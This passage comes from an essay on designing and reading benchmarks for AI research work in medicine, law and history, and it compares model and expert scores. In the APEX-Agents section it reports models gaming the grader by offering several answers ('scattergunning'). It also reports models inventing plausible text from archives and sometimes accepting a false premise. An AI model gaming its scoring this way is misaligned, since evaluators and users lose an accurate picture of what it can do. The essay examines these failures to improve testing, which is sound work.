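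The triage result comes from Brodeur and colleagues, who used unedited notes from 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. They asked o1 and two attending physicians for a diagnosis at three points. Two other physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, when much more information was available, o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients.

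That is strong evidence that a model can reason from incomplete evidence, although two physicians in one hospital are a small sample. Emergency doctors also have other priorities at triage, mainly deciding how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of their other results are weaker than the headline figures. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, and doctors with their usual reference works had 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. On five patient-management cases, the model scored 89% and the doctors 34%. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". A marking scheme that gives a point for each sensible step favours longer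 lists, and a busy doctor will usually write a shorter list than a model.

Another study seems to contradict the triage result. According to Medical Economics, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 cases presented in stages. With complete information, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. But they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

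The two studies may be measuring different things. Brodeur and colleagues counted a list of possible diagnoses as a success if it contained the right one or something very close. Such a list can still omit a dangerous condition that a careful doctor would want to rule out. When they checked for these "cannot-miss" diagnoses in a separate set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors. A test of early diagnosis should therefore report whether the list includes the right answer and whether it omits any cannot-miss diagnoses.

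### Marking free-form conversations

Many health questions people ask models do not end in a diagnosis. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests replies to 5,000 realistic conversations, most of them with patients. For each conversation, 262 physicians working as a group produced a separate rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Another language model marks which criteria a reply meets.

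Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. In an invented example, a parent says a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. A reply might earn 10 points for sending the family to urgent care, 6 for explaining why fever is more dangerous at that age, and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and lose 8 for giving a dose. A reply that recommends urgent care, asks about other symptoms and gives a dose would earn 6 points out of 20, or 30%.

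At launch, o3 scored 60%, Grok 3 54% and Gemini 2.5 52%, The Decoder reported. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had scored 32%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* adds that o3 and GPT-4.1 also outscored replies by physicians. OpenAI cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to patients.

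HealthBench is harder than a licensing quiz, but it does not necessarily test research skill. In the ibuprofen example, a model mostly needs to know the standard advice and state it clearly, and it has no evidence to appraise. *GAPS* (2025) also criticizes HealthBench's rubrics for having no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence behind them. GAPS derives its own rubrics from clinical guidelines. This makes the criteria easier to justify, but it rewards a model for agreeing with the guideline rather than for judging whether the trials behind it were sound.

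Later tests come closer to doctors' own work. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, has 525 tasks selected from over 15,000 candidate conversations between clinicians and a model. Its scoring adjusts for reply length, which should reduce the advantage of long lists (*InclusionMed*, 2026). PhysicianBench, also from 2026, has 100 tasks based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. A model has to search a patient's records, decide what to do, enter the orders and write the notes, and it passes only if it clears every checkpoint.

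Scores on medical quizzes are an imperfect guide to scores on open-ended tests. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the multiple-choice and other automatically checkable benchmarks but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 came fifth on the automatically checkable benchmarks and first on the open-ended ones. An OpenAI model did much of the open-ended grading, which may have helped GPT-5.2. But NOHARM, a test of 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, produced similar evidence. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that safety was only moderately correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and that some models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

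### When members of the public use a model

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial by a team at Oxford led by Andrew Bean, tested how much models help such people. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read everyday descriptions of medical problems, such as a young man's sudden severe headache on a night out with friends. They then had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

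Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while those in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The Oxford team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People in the control group | 47.0% | About the same as people using a model |

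People with a model were worse at naming the condition than people without one, even though the models alone could nearly always name it. This result matters to anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to patients, but it measures the joint performance of a person and a model. A wrong answer could mean that the person left out a symptom, that the model failed to ask about it, or that the person didn't take the model's good advice, and the transcripts contain examples of all three. In many conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition that the participant left out of their answer.

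Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model. In a 2024 trial on six diagnostic cases, doctors scored 74% on their own and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial on managing patients, though, doctors scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%).

The Oxford result also raises doubts about simulated patients. When the team replaced the human participants with language models, the simulated users did considerably better, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. Ravenda and colleagues' simulated patient answers every question accurately from a script, which few frightened people do. The three models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing context, so a repeat might produce different results.

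### Appraising and combining studies

None of these tests requires judging whether a medical study is credible, which is the closest equivalent in medicine to asking who wrote Joseph Warren's letter and why. PubMedQA comes a little closer because its yes-no-maybe questions include a study's abstract without the conclusion. One question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces irregular heartbeats afterwards.

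PubMedQA requires a small amount of evidentiary reasoning, and Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best models beat the human reference score. Their fourteen models scored much closer together on PubMedQA (74.8% to 81.6%) than on MedQA (67.5% to 94.7%). This may be because knowing more medicine doesn't help much with reading an abstract, or because disputable answers in the key keep even good readers from scoring much above 80%. The model can accept a study's findings without considering how the researchers chose their patients or how many dropped out.

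Systematic reviews do require this. Reviewers collect all the trials on a question, judge their quality, and combine the results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) took questions from 100 such reviews, gave 24 models the underlying studies, and checked whether they reached the reviewers' conclusions. Larger models were not consistently better, and extra training on medical texts made models worse. The models were also too ready to accept the findings of low-quality studies, which the human reviewers had treated with more suspicion.

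This is some of the best evidence that a model can know medicine well and still be poor at source criticism. It isn't conclusive, since the models are from early 2025 or before. Competent reviewers also sometimes disagree about the same trials, so a model that departs from the published conclusion is not always wrong.

Test designers could get a clearer answer by changing one fact about a trial, as with the author of the letter about the burning mill. Suppose two trials have tested a drug that might prevent deaths after a heart attack:

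| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Large trial | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

In one version, both trials assigned patients to the drug at random. The small trial's result could easily be due to chance. The large one makes it very unlikely that the drug prevents ten deaths per hundred patients, although it can't rule out one or two. A model that only reports one positive and one negative trial and calls the evidence mixed has not combined their results.

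In the other version, the doctors in the large trial chose who got the drug and gave it mostly to the sickest patients. Those patients were more likely to die to begin with, so equal death rates might mean that the drug helped them. The numbers are the same in both versions, but here the right conclusion is that nobody knows whether the drug works. As with the letters, a model should get credit only if it gets both versions right.

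A task that uses invented trials would not test the search for trials, which is a large part of a reviewer's job and includes finding unpublished trials with disappointing results.

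## Setting research tasks in law

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Law graduates in most American states must pass a bar exam before they can practise. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a combined score of 297, above even the 273 that Arizona required. Journalists and legal scholars widely repeated the percentile.

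### How the comparison group changed GPT-4's percentile

Half of the Uniform Bar Examination's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two practical tasks that candidates complete using only documents the examiners supply. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, or 298 in total.

The examiners publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it calculated its figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) worked out where the same score would fall in four different groups.

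| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th percentile | About 95th | About 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February figure is too high because most February candidates failed the exam the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. About 23% of July candidates are also repeating it, so Martínez next estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone.

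The last step was to compare GPT-4 only with people who could become lawyers, by dropping everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On Martínez's estimates, 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and 31% failed. That leaves 31% who passed with a lower score than GPT-4. They are 45% of the 69% who passed, which gives the 45th percentile. (The article's abstract says 48th.)

On the written half, GPT-4 outscored only about 15% of those who passed. Even that figure depends on a doubtful score, because the researchers who ran the simulated exam marked the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or examiners' training. At first, they also knew which answers were GPT-4's. They compared its essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown.

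Martínez replicated GPT-4's multiple-choice score, but the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of questions correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among candidates who passed.

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The two sides disagree about GPT-4's percentile, but it almost certainly passed. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270, and about 96% of first-time candidates score above 112 on that half. A candidate can therefore pass comfortably while writing much worse than most new lawyers.

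American bar examiners have since reduced how much candidates must memorise. In July 2026, some states gave the NextGen bar exam for the first time. Candidates still answer some questions from memory, but for other tasks the exam supplies the statutes and cases they need, extending an approach used in the older exam's practical tasks. This makes it easier to set the same task for people and models, since both can work from the same documents. Examiners could also alter the supplied law to check that a model is using it and not reciting the real law from memory.

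### What legal research adds to knowing the rule

Even an exam that supplies the law leaves out much of legal research, because the examiners have already found the right documents. A practicing lawyer has to find the statute or court decision that establishes a rule, check that it still stands, reconcile it with other decisions, and apply it to disputed facts.

In an invented example, a tenant wants a deposit back. A model correctly says the landlord had 30 days to return it, and cites *Alder v. Finch*, a 1988 decision of the state's highest court. But the court overruled *Alder* in 2015, and the 30-day limit is law today only because the legislature restored it in 2017.

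The model's answer would get full marks on a quiz that asked for the deadline, but a lawyer who relied on it could still give the client bad advice. Under *Alder*, a late landlord owed the tenant double the deposit, but the statute requires only the deposit and sets a deadline only if the tenant has sent the landlord a new address in writing.

This tenant sent the address by text message. One appeal court held that a text counts as writing, in a case where the landlord replied to it. Another held that a text did not count, in a case where the tenant sent it to a number the landlord had stopped using. Both decisions fit a rule that the landlord must have received the message, although they seem to conflict. Here the landlord denies receiving the text, and the phone company's records show only that it reached the landlord's phone. A good memo would say that the tenant has the better argument,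 explain how that argument fits both decisions, and warn that a court might read them differently.

Test designers could turn this into a pair of tasks, like the letters about the burning mill. In the second version, the 2015 decision mentions *Alder* but leaves it in force, and the legislature never acts. The deadline is 30 days in both versions, but in the second, *Alder* is the right case to cite and the tenant can claim double. A model that knows the rule but doesn't check its authority will get one version wrong.

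### Citations that don't support the answer

Real legal research tools have made this kind of mistake. In *Hallucination-Free?*, which first appeared in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 legal questions to commercial products that search a legal database before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on about 43%.

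In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was real and the answer described its test accurately, so a check for invented citations would have missed the error.

Some of the Stanford questions contained false premises to provoke mistakes, so error rates in everyday use may have been lower, and the products have changed since. A later study by the testing company Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers on the same research questions. Evaluators, who did not know whose answers they were marking, judged whether each answer was accurate, supported by its citations, and easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

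Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers, though the lawyers did better on complex questions involving several jurisdictions. This is good evidence that AI can compete with lawyers on general research questions. The study did not include the market leaders, Lexis and Westlaw, so it doesn't show whether their products had improved.

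Vals AI's newer *Legal Research Bench* has models do research across many areas of US law. In its November 2026 update, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8% of the tests and took an average of 52 minutes on each.

### Law-school examinations

Law schools have long tested how students apply rules to new facts. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions from 340 University of Zurich examinations. The professors' model answers are the marking key for the open questions.

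In one question, a contract between two parties in Switzerland and one in France sends disputes to "arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts". The task is to decide whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the clause's validity if one Swiss party starts arbitration against the other. The act requires at least one party from outside Switzerland. The reference answer is no, because Switzerland's highest court counts only the parties to the proceedings, but it includes the caveat that others dispute this reading. One language model relied on the wrong article, answered yes, and scored 0.2 out of 1.

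A student needs to know the act and the court's interpretation of it, and also notice that the French party is not involved in this dispute. GPT-5 had the highest average on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for GPT-4o. A model can still lose marks for failing to recall a Swiss statute that any lawyer would look up.

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of answer options on 385 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options but 35.6% with 32. Most of the drop comes from how they built the questions, though they suggest that it exposes guessing. Each question has five statements, and each option labels them true or false in a different combination. Five statements allow exactly 32 combinations, so with 32 options a model has to classify all five correctly. With four, it can misclassify a statement and still choose the right option because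 that option is the closest match to its answers.

Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, and picks the option closest to its judgements. It would score about 35% with 32 options and 71% with four. Those figures are close to Gemini's, so the same knowledge of law could produce both scores.

Few human scores are available for comparison with these results. On 30 four-option questions about Swiss law, an undergraduate law student got 60% and a jurist with doctoral training got 80%. Fan and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison on the open questions, partly because students write short answers under time pressure.

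### Clients who leave out facts

Unlike an examiner, who states the facts, a client often leaves out the ones that hurt their case. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *PLawBench*, a set of 850 questions based on Chinese judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. In 60 of them, a client tells a muddled story, for example saying that someone "defrauded" them when the events do not meet the legal definition of fraud. The model earns marks by asking about the missing facts. Another 750 ask for an analysis of a case, and the remaining 40 ask the model to draft a court document.

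GPT-5.2 has the highest reported score of the 24 models, 69.7%, and GPT-4o has the lowest, 35.8%, but GPT-5.2's lead may be an error. Its reported average for drafting, 68.6, is higher than its scores for both kinds of document, 58.3 and 63.4. If those two scores are right, its overall score should be 67.3, just behind GPT-5's 67.8.

The marks for case analysis show where models lost points.

| Part of the analysis | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
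|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the relevant facts | 88.3% | 83.6% | 77.8% |
| Conclusion | 69.9% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Reasoning | 60.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Citing the right statutes | 48.6% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

All 24 models did worst on statutes. Shi and colleagues looked closely at six leading models and found that five had cited old or repealed versions. This resembles the history results, where models seemed to lack facts at least as much as reasoning. A good legal database would correct many of these errors, so the low scores are a poor guide to how a model with access to one would do.

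A database wouldn't help as much with another mistake. Models sometimes drafted a lawsuit exactly as the client asked, even when the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court. A lawyer should tell the client so before drafting anything.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers legal advice more broadly. Lawyers wrote 500 tasks for it, based on their own work and on questions from clients. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, some of which subtract points, for instance for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The tasks require "substantial analysis, interpretation, or creative thinking", and models can complete them without searching, so the benchmark mainly tests reasoning and judgement.

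In the first results, the best model scored 0.50 on the full legal set and 0.37 on its hard half. The hard half consists of the 250 tasks on which the tested models had scored lowest, so the lower score is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

In early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale AI's *PRBench Legal* with 61.2%, followed by an open version of the same model and Claude Fable 5.1, with 58.8%. GPT-5 Pro, one of the leaders a year earlier, had 49.9%. OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had only 48.3% and 43.1%. They may be worse at legal advice, or they may write shorter answers that mention fewer of the points on the rubric. No lawyer's score is available for comparison, so 61% could be better or worse than a competent lawyer would score.

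### Work on a whole case file

In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a model has to find the answer in a large set of files. Teams of professionals created the files by acting out projects for five to ten days, sending emails, doing research and producing documents. The benchmark then sets other tasks that use these files. The 160 law tasks come from 12 projects with an average of 161 files each, and experts estimated that a task would take a lawyer 2.4 hours. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

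Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes a task about a ship accident. The model has to read a summary of the claims, a survey of the ship and the relevant law, and calculate the most that each of two companies could owe under the US Oil Pollution Act. To pass, it must give $56,709,300 for each company and identify the two amounts as equal.

This is realistic work, and a model can't do it by recalling the act. But the developers turned web search off and made sure the files contained everything needed. The model has to find the law among the files, but it doesn't have to search a legal database or discover that a later decision has changed the law. The single correct figure also leaves little room for interpretation. Harvey LAB, a newer set of 1,749 legal tasks, comes closer to that part of the job. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the model must search a client's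 files, decide what is relevant and produce a finished document.

In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 25.9% of the APEX-Agents law tasks. By early September, GPT-6 Astra passed 67.9%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mercor's page on corporate lawyers later listed its pass rate as 73.4%. Its average score with partial credit was 88.9%.

Some of the improvement on APEX-Agents came from exploiting the marking criteria. The original criteria checked only whether an answer contained the right information, so a model could score higher by offering several answers. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". A model that gave two liability figures for the shipping accident could pass if either was right, though a partner would not know which to use. Mercor removed the scores of models that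 did this from the leaderboard.

Version 1.1, from September 2026, gives no credit for such answers. It has 240 tasks, 80 of them in law, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. Bennett and colleagues also made the tasks clearer, which raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 led at first with 68.6% across law, banking and consulting. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

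Training on similar tasks can also raise the scores. In February 2026, Mercor (2026) reported that a small model took first place on the law tasks after training on 2,000 expert-written examples. The model may have learned skills that lawyers use, or mainly how to score well on this kind of test. Testing it on legal work in a different format would help show which.

Mercor says that senior lawyers still do better at precise legal work, but it reports no lawyers' scores on these tasks. Vidgen and colleagues had experts attempt 96 tasks drawn from all three professions. The experts took an average of 1.4 hours per task, but the published results do not show how many would have passed.

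### Law students working with a model

Most lawyers who use a model will check and edit what it writes, so, as with doctors, the model's score when tested alone may not predict how much it helps them. Two randomised trials with law students directly measured how much a model helped.

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students in Minnesota realistic legal tasks to complete with or without GPT-4. Graders did not know who had used the model. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently, even though it had scored in the top 10% of bar candidates. Where it did improve quality, the weakest students gained most.

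In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and other colleagues tested two newer tools with 127 law students: OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which searches a legal database. Both improved the quality and speed of the students' work. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but also some hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

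A bar-exam score could not have predicted that difference, because the exam does not require candidates to find and cite real cases. But two trials with three tools are too few to show whether models with better test scores generally help people produce better work. The participants were students, and the tools might improve experienced lawyers' work less, or experienced lawyers might be better at catching a model's mistakes.

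### How quickly the scores have risen

In January 2026, a journalist concluded from the first APEX-Agents results that lawyers were safe from AI, at least for now. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 30% across the three professions, and the same journalist published another article, which AI News reposted as *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026). Since then, the best scores on two of the legal tests have improved at very different rates.

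| Test | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, law tasks | 25.9% (January 2026) | 73.4% (October 2026) |
| PRBench, full legal set | 50% (November 2025) | 61.2% (December 2026) |

The APEX-Agents figures seem to come from the same 160 tasks, but between the two measurements Mercor changed the software that runs the models, so better models may not account for the whole rise. A gain of 47 points in nine months is still too large to dismiss. An argument that models can't do legal work because they failed three quarters of these tasks in January is out of date.

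PRBench is weaker evidence of a lasting gap than it looks. Scores have risen by only 11 points in about a year, and some new models do worse than old ones. This could be because legal judgement is harder to learn than finding and combining facts in a file, because developers have trained their models more on tasks with a definite answer, or because a rubric with around 17 criteria requires more than a good lawyer would put in a reply. Having lawyers answer the same questions would show whether the rubric requires too much.

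## Deciding what sources and tools the model may use

When lawyers forget a statute or historians forget a date, they look it up. A closed-book test requires answers from memory, while an open-book test allows documents, search or other tools. Researchers often give models closed-book tests, then compare the results with the work of people who could consult sources. Historians' average score on ProHist-Bench, the test on China's imperial examinations, more than doubled when they could use reference works.

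### Four conditions

Suppose the question is what Joseph Warren's letter can show about who fired first at Lexington. A tester could ask it under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model gets | What it mainly tests | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The question | Recall, and reasoning about remembered facts | A missing fact looks like bad reasoning, or the model repeats a historian's published argument |
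| Fixed packet | The letter and a few other documents | Source criticism, evidentiary reasoning and interpretive synthesis | The tester has already found the relevant documents, and the model may recognise them |
| Closed archive | Thousands of documents and a search tool | The same three skills, plus finding evidence | The search tool is poor, or a document gives the answer away |
| Open web | Whatever it can find | The whole job of research | Some pages hold the test's answers, and the web changes between runs |

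A fixed packet of sources is the best choice for testing judgement, because everyone starts with the same evidence. Wineburg used a packet with eight documents with his historians and students. But a fixed packet is a poor predictor of how a model would do in a real archive, where nobody has selected the relevant documents in advance.

Asking the same questions under several conditions helps show where a model goes wrong. Suppose it scores 35% from memory, 70% with a packet of relevant documents, and 50% with an archive that contains the packet. It can evidently use the documents, but it loses 20 points because it doesn't find them or because irrelevant ones distract it. Adding a few dozen irrelevant documents to the packet would help separate these explanations. The tester can also remove the key document. If the model is just as confident in its conclusion without it, the conclusion didn't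 rest on that document.

Testers should choose tools as carefully as sources. A calculator hardly matters in a test of source criticism, but a translation program matters a great deal if the source is in Old Uighur. Testers should list every tool the model may use, and give human participants the same ones if they plan to compare their scores with the model's.

### Historians with and without their books

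Gao and colleagues had around 20 history professors and doctoral students take ProHist-Bench under two conditions, from memory and with reference works. The models worked from memory only. The table shows the scores of the historians and the two best models on the three tasks compared.

| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians, from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.33 |
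| Gemini 3 Pro, from memory | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.17 |
| Qwen3-235B, from memory | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 33.97 |
| Historians, with references | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.67 |

(The models' scores differ by several points from those in the main results, perhaps because the historians answered only some of the questions.)

Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.5 points lower than the historians with references. When both worked from memory, the model scored almost five points higher, mainly because it did much better on the factual questions. Access to references raised the historians' average by 31 points, more than the gap between them and the model, so that gap does not by itself show a large difference in ability.

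No model took the test under the historians' open-book conditions, so we don't know whether Gemini 3 Pro would score 61 with the same books. A model might gain much less from a library than a historian, who knows which books to open and which to distrust.

Gao and colleagues also interpret the gap in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that the best models are competitive on reasoning but far behind open-book historians on terms and facts. In an appendix, they write that models "excel at static retrieval" but lag in synthesis and reasoning.

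Neither account fits the scores. The best model on each task trails the historians who had references by 37.1 points on terms, 12.4 on facts and 22.2 on reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the gaps are 38.4, 12.4 and 28.7. If the models had strong recall and weak reasoning, they should have come closest on terms, since defining a term is mostly recall, but they were furthest behind there.

Part of the explanation may be that books help more with some kinds of question than others. References raised the historians' scores by 39 points on terms, 30 on facts and 25 on reasoning. One entry in a specialist dictionary can define an obscure term, but putting together an argument usually requires reading more than one page. The 125 works behind the questions include a dictionary of the examinations. If the historians taking the test used some of the same works, they could have looked up the points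 the rubric rewards.

### Wikipedia is not a research library

Gao and colleagues gave models passages from Chinese Wikipedia. A program divided the encyclopedia into passages, selected those closest in meaning to the question, and added them to the prompt. Unlike a historian, who can follow a promising footnote to the book it cites, the models could not look for further sources.

Of the 17 models that gave usable answers to the plain prompt, 13 scored higher with retrieval than with the plain prompt, and the average gain across all 17 was about three points. The retrieval prompt also told the model to act as an expert research assistant, so the retrieved passages may not account for all of the gain. Gao and colleagues report that retrieval did worse than expected, because models scored higher on average when the prompt instead told them to act as a senior historian or listed what a full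 answer should cover.

The effect of retrieval also depended on the type of question. Of the four special prompts that Gao and colleagues tried, the one with retrieval gave the best average on factual questions and the worst on questions about terms. Adding more passages didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.35 with ten passages and 25.51 with 100.

Gao and colleagues themselves blame the collection for having too little good material on ancient history. An encyclopedia for general readers is a poor substitute for the specialist works behind the questions. A fairer trial would put those works into a searchable archive and let both historians and models use it. Copyright would make that archive hard to share with anyone who wanted to repeat the trial.

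### Historians who gave models the documents

Some historians have tested models on documents from their own research. *The leading AI models are now good historians* (Breen, January 2025) describes three trials with models that are now long out of date.

In the first, GPT-4o transcribed and translated a passage in sixteenth-century Italian handwriting. It made about half a dozen small errors, none of which changed the meaning much. In the second, o1 analysed a page of medical recipes from Mexico. It misread "physical explanation" as "poetic explanation", and suggested a date in the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, although the manuscript is from the 1770s. But it pointed out an object on a painted figure's chest that Breen had missed. Breen thinks the object is a portable medicine chest.

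The third trial came closest to interpretive synthesis. Breen gave o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 notes on what the psychologist William James had written about the statistics pioneer Francis Galton, and asked for new interpretations. One of o1's ideas was that James defended the mind as a private place that Galton's measurements could not reach. Breen judged the work close to a first-year doctoral student's, "high level and well-informed, but predictable".

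Breen supplied the sources in every case, as Willison (2025) points out in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*, although some critics assumed he was praising the models' memory. His tests were therefore fixed-packet trials, and their results don't conflict with low scores on HiST-LLM, which tests recall of obscure facts. Memory may still have helped, because the Mexican manuscript is online and James's writings are well known.

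In *The Sugar Loaf Test*, Humphries (2025) much more convincingly ruled out the possibility that the model remembered the document. Humphries had photographed an eighteenth-century merchant's ledger in Albany, New York. The archive had miscatalogued it for almost 200 years, and Humphries could find no historian who had cited it. One entry records a loaf of sugar, the figures "14 5", a price of one shilling and fourpence, and a total of 19 shillings and a penny.

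The figures make sense only to someone who knows that merchants sold sugar loaves by weight. With 12 pence to the shilling, the total is 229 pence and the price is 16 pence a pound. Dividing the total by the price gives 14 5/16 pounds. A pound has 16 ounces, so the loaf weighed 14 pounds 5 ounces. Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 20 attempts.

A model could still have learned that particular price and total from a similar ledger. Humphries therefore removed the unit prices and column totals from the image and told Gemini, falsely, that the amounts were in an invented currency of snorks, quants and kales. Gemini went along with this in 11 of 20 attempts. It objected in the other nine, and in one answer it gave evidence from the page: thirty gallons of rum cost £6 15s, or 4s 6d a gallon, and the price of three-quarters of a gallon elsewhere in the ledger fitted ordinary British money.

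Checking a statement about a document against the document itself is basic to a historian's work. Here a model did it unprompted, but only about half the time. This result comes from one page and one historian's assessment, so we can infer little from it about how often models would do it elsewhere.

### Reading problems and stray memories

The same trial shows how a packet of images can mislead a tester. GPT-5.1 misread the sugar entry as 15¼ pounds at one shilling and threepence. Its arithmetic was slightly off too, but a test can't fairly measure a model's reasoning about a page it can't read. Testers can avoid this by running the test twice, once with photographs and once with typed transcripts.

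In 2025, models differed widely in how accurately they read handwriting. Humphries and Leddy (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, tested models on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67% of characters wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 got 4.28%, and OpenAI's model got 16.81%. Most of Gemini's errors were in punctuation, capitalization and similar details. Newer models may have narrowed these differences.

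Supplying a document does not stop a model from using its memory. FromThePage, a transcription service, describes Gemini working on a page full of unfamiliar French names. The model's reasoning linked Fish Creek, Batoche and the word "Rebel" to Canada's North-West Rebellion of 1885. A historian would make the same connection, and it probably helps with hard-to-read names.

The same habit can also lead a model to report words that aren't on the page. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive*, a study of Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 sometimes lost track of an article and invented historically plausible text. A marker who checks only whether an answer is plausible would miss the invented text. The model should have to quote the words it relies on, so that a program can look for them in the transcript.

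### Models that search for what they already believe

A model with a search tool may still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this problem on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries. A tester who saw only the model's score with search would credit it with finding many answers it could give without searching.

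The researchers then removed every document supporting the right answer from a closed archive and let six models search what was left, which was all irrelevant or misleading. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers conclude that models mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and go wrong when they can't.

That may be too harsh. A careful historian would also hesitate to assert something the archive doesn't support, and this scoring doesn't distinguish caution from confusion. The search records are stronger evidence. More than half of the models' queries started from ideas they generated rather than from something they had read. When they retrieved a document that supported the answer, the four models examined used it less than a third of the time.

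To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so much of the models' drop probably came from no longer being able to rely on memory.

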